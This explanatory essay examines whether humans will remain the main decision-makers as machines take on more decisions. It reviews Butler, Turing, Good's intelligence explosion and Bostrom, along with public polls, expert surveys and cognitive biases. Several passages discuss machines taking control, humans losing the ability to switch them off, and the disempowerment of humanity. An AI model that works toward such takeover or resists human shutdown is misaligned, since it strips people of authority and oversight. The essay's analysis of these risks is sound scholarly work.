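# The expectation that humans will remain the main decision-makers, and how to plan in case they do not

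## What does it mean to expect that humans will stay in charge?

The *expectation of continuity* is the belief that humans will keep making the important decisions, whether or not the evidence supports it. Many long-range plans depend on this belief. An actuary who projects pension contributions forty years ahead assumes that people will still be earning wages, and company law generally assumes that people will sit on the board. Machines already make many smaller decisions, such as which advertisement a reader sees or whether a card payment goes through, and how much more decision-making they will take over is an open question.

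A *machine actor* is a software or robotic system that takes consequential actions without a person choosing each one. The *principal economic actor* is the kind of agent that makes most of an economy's production, purchase and investment decisions. Humans currently fill this role, mostly through households and firms. Some people think it is reasonable to expect this to last. Others suspect a *continuity bias*, meaning that people expect continuity more firmly than the evidence warrants. The phrase is a working label, not an established diagnosis in psychology, and using it here does not imply that either side is right.

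### Four senses of dominance

Someone who says that humans are dominant may mean that humans are the most capable thinkers, make most of the decisions, earn most of the income, or hold final legal and political authority. These usually go together, so people don't distinguish them in everyday speech. But some can be true without the others, as an imaginary investment fund can show.

Suppose a fund has three owners and its software places every trade, about forty thousand a day. None of the owners could explain why the software bought copper this morning, but they keep all the profit and can close the fund whenever they like.

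| Sense of dominance | What to check | Who is dominant in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Who does the work better | The software at trading, the owners at nearly everything else |
| Decisions | Whose choices fix the outcome | The software, trade by trade |
| Income | Who receives the proceeds | The owners |
| Authority | Who may overrule or stop the other | The owners |

A lawyer would probably say that humans are in charge of the fund, and a trader who used to work there would probably say they are not, even though the two agree on every fact about it.

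The answer in the row on decisions depends on how one counts. The software makes practically all of the decisions by number, but the owners decided how much money to put in and how much risk to run, and those two choices may matter more than a year of trades. Signatures are also a poor guide to who decides. Suppose a regulator made one of the owners approve each day's trades, and she signed forty thousand lines without reading them. She would be making the *nominal* decision, the one a person signs, but the software would still be making the *effective* decision, the choice that determines the outcome.

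Authority can weaken in practice in a similar way, even if it remains intact in law. The right to close the fund is useful only while the owners can tell when to use it and can bear the consequences. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about machines in general in 1960. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the period, he thought machines had become so fast that people might learn too late when to switch them off.

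Title and income can be separated from decision-making even without machines, as when a child inherits a throne and a regent governs. Because of this, a forecast that "humans will stay in charge" cannot be scored until the forecaster says which sense of "in charge" they mean. Two people can appear to disagree when one is thinking of parliaments and the other of purchasing departments.

### When an expectation counts as a bias

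A bias is a tendency for errors to run in one direction. Suppose five forecasters each predict the year in which software will take over some task, and the error is the forecast year minus the actual year. Errors of −6, +4, −3, +7 and −2 years average zero, so these forecasters are inaccurate but show no bias as a group. Errors of +3, +9, +5, −1 and +4 years average +4, so this group expected people to keep the task four years longer, on average, than they did. The same pattern across many tasks and groups would be evidence of continuity bias. Probabilities can be checked in the same way. If people gave a one-in-ten chance to each of fifty such takeovers, their forecasts would imply about five takeovers. If fifteen happened, they were too confident in continuity.

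Machines have not become the principal economic actors, so there is no outcome against which to measure predictions about whether they will. A prediction that machines will rule by a given year can be proved wrong when that year ends, but a prediction that humans will stay in charge indefinitely can be proved wrong only once they no longer are. Until then it will appear correct, whether or not the reasoning behind it was good.

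So besides comparing the expectation with outcomes, we need to ask how confident a careful person should have been, given what anyone could have known at the time. We can ask this before the outcome is known. But someone has to judge what the evidence supported, and people judge that badly once they know how things turned out.

The two checks can give different verdicts on the same people. I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that when the first flexible computers were under construction most scientists had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Good, a British statistician, put this down to "primitive scientific induction": in effect, no machine had ever thought, so none would. That is a complaint about evidence. The counter-evidence he offered was modest but real, consisting of programs that played draughts and programs that proved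 elementary theorems, sometimes more elegantly than their programmers would have managed. In the same essay he guessed that machines brighter than the best human scientists would arrive in 1978. They did not, and on that date the outcome favoured the scientists he was criticising. (One miss does not convict Good of a bias in the opposite direction, either. A long run of such misses might.)

Three other things are easy to confuse with a continuity bias. One is a correct forecast. If humans still run the economy in 2050, everyone who expected that will have been right, including people who never thought about it. There are also serious arguments that continuity is the sound inference from what we know.

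A belief is wishful when someone holds it because they want it to be true. Turing suspected in 1950 that some people denied that machines could think because the consequences would be too dreadful, an attitude he called "heads in the sand". Such a belief can still be true by luck. People can also be biased without wishing for anything. A planner who projects last year's figures into next year, for example, may be biased towards continuity without caring who runs the world.

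People may also be determined that humans *should* stay in charge, whether or not they expect it to happen. A legislator may vote to keep human judges because she expects software to replace them otherwise. If enough people act on that resolve, they can make the forecast that humans will stay in charge come true. The resolve and the forecast are easy to confuse in an interview, where a person asked "will humans remain in control?" may instead answer whether they should.

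### Early statements of the contrary view

The idea that machines might displace humans is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler later reworked it for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* that Darwin took offence.

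Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humankind in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it. He argued mainly from the speed of machines' development. Machinery had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed, and engineers were adding self-regulating mechanisms that he thought would one day do for machines what intellect had done for people. He also thought humans were growing dependent on machines, because more people every day spent their lives tending them. Machines still needed humans to build and repair them, so he expected them to treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs. But he thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines held the real supremacy.

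The argument from tending is weaker than it looks, as Butler's own comparison with horses shows. People feed horses, stable them and call the vet, and nobody concludes that the horses are in charge, so looking after something is little evidence of who decides. Butler made a better argument at the end of the letter, where he called for the destruction of every machine and then remarked that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. This is a claim about authority, since a power to abolish machines is hardly a power if no one could use it. The passage also puts an expectation that humans will lose control next to a demand that they keep it, which is a good reason to distinguish the two.

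Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), reads Butler as ridiculing the opponents of the machine age. His letter supports that reading well, since it looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". But the argument about speed does not depend on whether he was serious.

The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a lecture to a Manchester society, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (c. 1951). He asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had begun, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, citing *Erewhon*.

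In a BBC talk of the same year, *Can digital computers think?*, Turing was more careful about control. He said people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. In the terms used above, humans would have lost first place in capability but kept authority. He also suggested why people expect continuity. Pigs or rats might supersede us in principle, but we have lived beside them for so long without their growing much cleverer that we have stopped worrying. Turing did not think this reassurance applied to machines. He said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

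Neither talk explains why thinking better would lead to being in control. Later writers have tried to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a book that the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised, argued that the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the species themselves, and that ours would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. The comparison gives some reason to think that greater capability brings power. It is imperfect, because no animal designed us or set the terms on which we started, and Bostrom himself stressed that humans have the first move.

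Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. In a 1959 lecture, which Stafforini quotes, he described machines designing better machines until people no longer needed to work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the well-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, and he remarked that even highly intelligent people overlooked the explosion.

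The argument depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If every new machine is 50 per cent more capable than its designer, the tenth is nearly 58 times as capable as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time (50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5), capability never reaches 2.4 times the starting point, however many generations follow. Good knew that there might be a ceiling, but in the 1962 essay he called it "odds on" that there was none and offered little argument for this.

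Good did not conclude that humans must lose authority. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which makes the sentence far more cheerful. His 1962 essay describes in more detail how machines might become dominant in some senses but not others. In it, the machines do the hardest science while human scientists "take a back seat". Low-grade robots take orders from people, though the robots' brains are inside the main machines, and a single machine ends up under the control of the United Nations. The machines also give political and economic advice, which Good expected to be effective if it was sensible and came in sufficiently impressive boxes. He was joking,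 but machines could really come to make the effective decisions this way while people still made them in name.

In "The Fourth Discontinuity" (1967), the historian Bruce Mazlish wrote about people's reluctance to accept that they are continuous with machines. He built on Freud's idea, restated by the psychologist Jerome Bruner, that science had dealt human pride three blows. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud showed that the conscious mind is not fully in control. Each removed a sharp break, or discontinuity, that people were reluctant to give up. Mazlish thought the fourth, between humans and machines, would also have to go, because the same concepts now helped to explain both brains and computers. His 1993 book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, went much further. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argued that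 people differ from machines only in degree, and predicted that increasingly mechanical humans might turn into something like a new species. In that future it would no longer be clear whether humans or machines were in charge. Kirkus Reviews found the book provocative but ultimately unconvincing.

If Mazlish was right about the reluctance, it would help explain a continuity bias, but it would not show that the belief people are clinging to is false. His three precedents are all boundaries that fell, so they leave out the ones that people defended correctly. In the 1900s, for example, sceptics defended the boundary between humans and animals by refusing to believe that a German horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, and the horse turned out to be reading its questioners' posture. Humans could also be the same kind of thing as machines without taking orders from them. A person could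 accept everything Mazlish wrote about brains and computers and still expect humans to own the companies and pass the laws.

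## What do the public and experts expect to happen?

Pollsters seldom ask who will make the important decisions in thirty years. They ask about jobs, so most of the evidence on whether people expect humans to remain the main decision-makers comes from answers about employment. Employment is an imperfect measure of who makes decisions. A warehouse packer replaced by a robot loses her income, but she made few decisions for the robot to take over. Software can also, in effect, take over a purchasing manager's decisions while he keeps his job, if he approves whatever it picks.

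### The country's jobs and one's own

Most Americans think AI will leave the country with fewer jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. It found that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Another 5 per cent expected more jobs, 10 per cent expected little difference and 14 per cent were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent in two years.

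The polling company Gallup found an even larger majority when it asked about the next ten years. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent said AI would reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. People are unlikely to think job losses are more probable within ten years than within twenty, so the difference between this poll and the twenty-year one probably comes from wording or sampling.

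Workers are much calmer about their own jobs. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026 and asked how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their current job within five years. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report that 18 per cent called this very or somewhat likely, up from 15 per cent in 2025, and that the figure was 23 per cent in companies that had adopted AI. They also describe a March 2026 Fox News poll in which about six in ten registered voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, while about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about losing their own job to it.

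Pew's 71 per cent and Gallup's 18 per cent are not directly comparable, because Pew asked about the next twenty years and Gallup about the next five. People can also consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If everybody knew that AI would abolish one job in ten, but nobody knew whose, everybody should expect fewer jobs and also expect that their own would probably survive.

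A better check is to compare the average risk that workers assign to their own jobs with the share of all jobs they expect to disappear, which should be about the same. Gallup's figures don't allow this comparison, because respondents gave answers like "somewhat likely" instead of probabilities. If the worried 18 per cent put their risk at 60 per cent and everyone else put theirs at 5 per cent, the average would be about 15 per cent. Workers would then be expecting slightly more than one job in seven to disappear within five years, which is not a complacent forecast.

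A Polish survey comes closer to a real test because it asked about the same risk to different people. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a representative sample of Poles who rated the risk from AI to "you and your close ones", to someone in their city, to a citizen and to a person anywhere in the world. The ratings rose at each step. The psychologist Paweł Muniak calls this pattern *unrealistic optimism*, the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. Some Poles must be mistaken if, on average, they rate themselves as safer than the average Polish citizen, although they might really be safer than people elsewhere. Poland Insight doesn't give the size of the gap, and the ratings covered the harms of AI in general, so they are weak evidence of what people expect for jobs.

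Unrealistic optimism is also a different error from continuity bias. Someone who believes that software will replace everyone except her expects enormous change but misjudges her own place in it. She may still prepare no more than a colleague who expects nothing to happen.

### An experiment with dates

People might pay more attention if they expected the change soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the procedure.

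Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

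Menon and Zhang found that the three groups who read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. But the nearer dates generally produced no more concern than the distant one, and the forecasts did not change which policies people supported. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this was worry about losing a job within the next decade, which is even more surprising given the forecast's distant date. Menon and Zhang suspect that readers found 2060 more believable.

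The researchers called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". This may reflect continuity bias, but a sensible person also discounts a forecast that she has little reason to trust. Suppose a nurse expects machines to take over her job in 2045 and gives the experts in the text one-twentieth of the weight in her new estimate. The 2026 text would bring her estimate forward by about a year, and the 2060 text would push it back by less than that. If people's guesses typically lie about twenty years from the average, the averages of two groups of 600 will often differ by a year through chance alone, so a small, reasonable response could easily look like no response. Teachers and nurses are still at work with 2026 nearly over, so doubting the earliest date looks reasonable.

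Policy views are even weaker evidence of what people expect. A person can become convinced that her job will disappear and still oppose a universal basic income because she thinks it costs too much.

Menon and Zhang's experiment could not show bias, because no group in it saw forecasts that automation would stall. If people ignored experts who predicted early automation but believed equally credible experts who predicted a stall, that would be evidence of bias.

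### What a standing panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP questions the same people repeatedly because one-off polls can't show whether individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper, explains that the project was started because there were many conflicting stories about AI but little systematic work on what experts and the public believed. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It also includes members of the public for comparison.

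The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round (Wave 8), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9, 11 per cent to level 10 and the remaining 30 per cent to level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost identical answers.

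The experts' favourite comparison is with electricity, which transformed nearly every industry while people went on running them. But they also gave a roughly one-in-nine chance to something on the scale of the rise of humans within fourteen years, so they don't seem to take continuity for granted.

The institute had asked the same question in summer 2025, so it could compare answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74 per cent) stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Of the rest, more had gone up (15 per cent) than down (11 per cent). Someone could revise her view of AI considerably and still stay within one point, because a whole point separates electricity from agriculture. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose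 from 38 to 53 per cent over the same nine months.

The panel also gave dates for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. LEAP's demanding definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a mediocre diplomat would not qualify.

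The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median forecasts were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate, since they combine medians that may belong to different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median date, assuming it happened, was 2047.

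Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said it already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but some of the difference between these researchers and the LEAP panel surely comes from the definition.

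Members of the public on the LEAP panel expect less from AI than the experts do. Their mean on Silver's scale was 7.25, almost unchanged since 2025. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on expert surveys, notes that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71 per cent of LEAP's forecasts. But GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey from the late 2010s in which Americans gave a 50 per cent chance that developers would build high-level machine intelligence by 2026, much sooner than experts then expected.

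### Every task, but not every occupation

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. To forecast human-level performance, it asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when the same will hold for every *occupation*. The two groups' answers differ by decades.

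| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) drew on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers and reported that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans in 122 years. The latest results appeared only in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed answers from 1,580 people, according to Portfolio.

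Taken literally, the dates are inconsistent because the one for occupations is later than the one for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. No individual researcher need have given contradictory answers, because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the group assigns different versions of its questions at random. But random assignment should also make the groups of respondents similar, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

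Perhaps the researchers who were asked about occupations were thinking about adoption. A hospital might keep employing human nurses long after someone had built a better robot, because the law required it or patients wanted it. If this explains the gap, researchers expect human work to continue for two generations after it stops being technically necessary.

The survey's wording is evidence against this reading. AI Impacts (2022) defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply. In the question about tasks, AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may still have had adoption in mind.

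The 56-year gap is also very long to explain by expected delays in adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that *could* do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He compares this with the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread through most jobs once it had become useful for them. Automating every occupation would take longer than automating half of them, but anyone who explains the 56 years this way still has to argue for very slow adoption.

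In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that did everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations". He wondered whether they were relying on a vague sense that life would stay normal. If so, the people who build these systems have continuity bias too, but the survey results can't rule out more ordinary explanations.

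One more mundane explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of the hardest case, so a researcher asked about every occupation may give a date for surgeons or judges. The last few per cent of tasks can make a large difference to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 about paid human tasks. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50 years.

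The way analysts calculate the published dates adds more uncertainty. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. In one version of the occupation question, the furthest date is fifty years away. Suppose a researcher answers 5 per cent for ten years, 10 per cent for twenty and 30 per cent for fifty. The researcher has not said when the probability reaches 50 per cent, so the analyst has to extrapolate. Extending a straight line through the last two answers gives 80 years, while assuming a constant yearly chance that matches the fifty-year answer gives 97.

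*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to a framing effect, in which answers change with how a question is asked. The survey paper says it is unclear why the gap is so large. Framing seems the better explanation, given the instructions and the size of the gap, but some of the gap may reflect a real belief that adoption will be slow. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to ask the same researchers when machines could do each job and when employers would use them for it.

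Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. A sample with more company researchers might therefore have given earlier dates. Those dates would not necessarily be more accurate, since people inside a company may know more about its systems but also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

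### The few questions about control

A few surveys come closer to asking who will be in charge. LEAP's Wave 8 included a question about whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Among experts, 58.3 per cent expected people to get better at it. Among the public, 36.9 per cent expected people to get better and 39 per cent expected them to get worse. But anyone who expected software to make most of these decisions would have had no obvious way to say so, because the question was only about how well people would make them.

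AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer to the general version of this question was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. This is one of the few expert questions that bears directly on who holds authority, because disempowerment means losing it. But the question combines two outcomes, and a researcher who answers 10 per cent may be thinking almost entirely of extinction. It also leaves out a peaceful handover, since many researchers would not call it a catastrophe if people gradually let machines run the economy and lived comfortably on the proceeds.

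*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments, including uncontrollable superintelligent AI. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 63 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

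When a pollster raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI, most Americans called it likely, which is evidence against the claim that most people take human control for granted. But they may not think about it at other times, and agreeing with a pollster has no consequences for them. The question as reported also has no date, so a respondent could expect humans to lose control in some distant century and still plan her career as if nothing would change.

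## Why would people expect human decision-makers to continue?

Psychologists have suggested many explanations for Americans' beliefs about automation, which Menon and Zhang called stubborn. Some are general habits of mind that would affect a forecast about petrol cars or the monarchy just as much. Others are reactions to the prospect of being outperformed by a machine. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) discuss many of them in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases, sometimes giving the same bias several names, and that nobody has worked out how most of them are connected.

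With a list that long, a critic can find a bias behind almost any opinion. For example, the *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Roy-Stang and Davies think it could make people overrate the danger from AI after watching a film about killer robots, or underrate it because nobody can remember a human extinction. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the heuristic alone which is larger. They suggest experiments that might help settle such questions, but their article is a review and they did not run any.

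The most direct evidence would come from people's checkable forecasts about machines. Most of the well-known experiments instead measured things like which investments students chose or how much people liked a painting.

### Preferring what is already there

*Status quo bias* is a preference for the present state of affairs beyond what its merits justify. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students. In one problem, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Some read that the inheritance was cash, while others read that the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing.

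When the inheritance was cash, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds. When the uncle already held the bonds, 47 per cent kept them, and when he held something else, only 21 per cent switched to them. The bonds offered the same return each time. Some of these groups had fewer than thirty students, so this one question is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in most of the other questions.

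Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to all the results. When an option was already in place, the share of students who chose it was about 17 percentage points plus 83 per cent of the share who chose it when no option was in place. An option that half the students would have picked on neutral terms therefore got about 59 per cent as the status quo. In a choice among four, an option that only 9 per cent would have picked got about 25 per cent, so unpopular options gained most from being the status quo.

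The students made hypothetical choices and were not paid, but the effect has replicated fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the problems in two experiments, each with just over 300 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in three problems, including the investment one, and little in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

None of these students was predicting anything. In the problem closest to our subject, they had to run a regional airline and lease aircraft for two years, with a new economic forecast each year and no charge for changing the fleet. Of the students who received a good forecast and then a bad one, 57 per cent chose the large fleet for the bad year, compared with 43 per cent of those who received the bad forecast first. The students who started with a large fleet seem to have been slow to respond to the bad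 forecast. But the two groups had 28 and 23 members, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Even if status quo bias affects only people's choices, forecasters should take it into account. Suppose 39 in 100 hospital boards would choose human schedulers over software if they were starting afresh. By the line Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to students' answers, about half the boards would keep human schedulers if they already had them. A forecaster who predicted that many of the schedulers would stay would be accounting for the boards' bias, without necessarily sharing it. Applying the line to hospital boards is a stretch, but the direction of the effect seems right.

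Status quo bias is a reason to expect that machines will take over decisions late, and that people will then be slow to take them back. Once a board has installed the software, the software becomes the status quo, and even a board that would never have chosen it may keep it for years.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also pointed out that in ordinary life people may not notice they have a choice. Their questionnaires always listed the alternatives, so they could not test this. A firm that renews its purchasing manager's contract every January may never have discussed whether software could do the job. Most people who expect humans to remain the main decision-makers are probably more like this firm than like the participants in the experiments.

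In 2009 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall described a related habit, which they called the *existence bias*. In their experiments people treated the mere existence of something as evidence that it was good. Imagining an event also made people think it more probable, and they then judged it more favourably. They moved from "it will probably happen" to "it is good". A continuity bias would need people to reason the other way, from "human control is good" to "human control will last", and the 2009 experiments offer less support for that.

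In later experiments, people also demanded stronger reasons for changing a rule than for keeping it. Someone who treated forecasts this way would demand a stronger argument that humans will lose their place as the main decision-makers than that they will keep it. That would be a continuity bias in the full sense, but the experiments concerned topics such as city ordinances and political candidates, so it is still a guess that people treat forecasts about AI the same way.

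The existence bias may not be universal either. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change showed the bias, while people who welcome change thought less of things that were common or long established. If people who welcome change are more likely to work on AI, developers may be biased against existing arrangements while the public is biased towards them.

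*System justification* is people's tendency to defend existing social arrangements as fair, sometimes even when those arrangements harm them. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory in 1994 to explain, for example, why members of a disadvantaged group might accept an unflattering stereotype of themselves. We may not need it to explain why people approve of human dominance, since humans benefit from it and self-interest would explain their approval. But the theory also implies that if machines already ran the economy, people might come to see that arrangement as fair, even if they had lost by it.

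In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. On one account he discusses, it makes sense to want to keep something valuable that already exists, even if one could replace it with something slightly better. A town might reasonably want to keep its human magistrates for this reason, though that doesn't mean it will.

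### Treating a warning as nothing unusual

Disaster researchers call it *normalcy bias* when people interpret the signs of a disaster as something ordinary. Residents who hear a flood warning may look out of the window, ring a neighbour and finish their dinner before deciding whether to leave. Similarly, someone who reads that a company has replaced its claims department with software might see it as ordinary cost-cutting.

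People who do nothing about a warning may still have judged its probability correctly. An office worker who has heard forty fire alarms in her career, all of them false, is right to think the next one is probably false too. She should still leave the building, because leaving takes ten minutes and staying might kill her. If she stays at her desk, she has judged the probability correctly but made the wrong decision. A government with no plan for an economy run by machines could be making the same mistake, so the lack of a plan is poor evidence of what its ministers believe.

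People underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, a better-measured habit that may make a loss of human control seem less likely than it is. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment in which participants chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Participants consistently preferred the second bet, although it had a 48 per cent chance of winning and the first had a 52 per cent chance.

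The gap between those two bets is small, but the effect could be larger when an outcome can happen in many ways. Suppose there are ten ways in which humans might cease to be the main decision-makers this century, each with a 5 per cent chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40 per cent, which a person who considered and dismissed each one separately would miss. But they would surely overlap, since most of them need the same technology to work, and if either all ten happen or none do, the chance is still 5 per cent.

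### Underestimating growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked what it would be in the tenth year of the series. The correct answer was about 22,000, and 90 per cent of participants guessed less than half that.

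A slower example shows more clearly how the error builds up. If a quantity is 1 today and doubles every four months, it was 0.5 four months ago. Someone who expects the last increase to repeat will add 0.5 every four months.

| Months from now | If it keeps doubling | If the last increase repeats | If growth slows towards a ceiling of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
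| 12 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 64 | 4 | 7.2 |

After four months the straight-line forecast is only a quarter too low, which could look like bad luck, but after two years the real figure is sixteen times the forecast. A planner who checks her forecast after the first few months and finds the error tolerable could still be badly wrong over the whole period.

Real participants did worse than the straight line. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and H. Timmers, 1978) gives a simple formula for their errors. When a series doubles at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by α × 2^β, where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, they treat a doubling as growth of about 15 per cent. Starting from 1, they would expect 2.3 after two years, or six doublings, when the answer is 64. Seeing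 more of the series did not help them.

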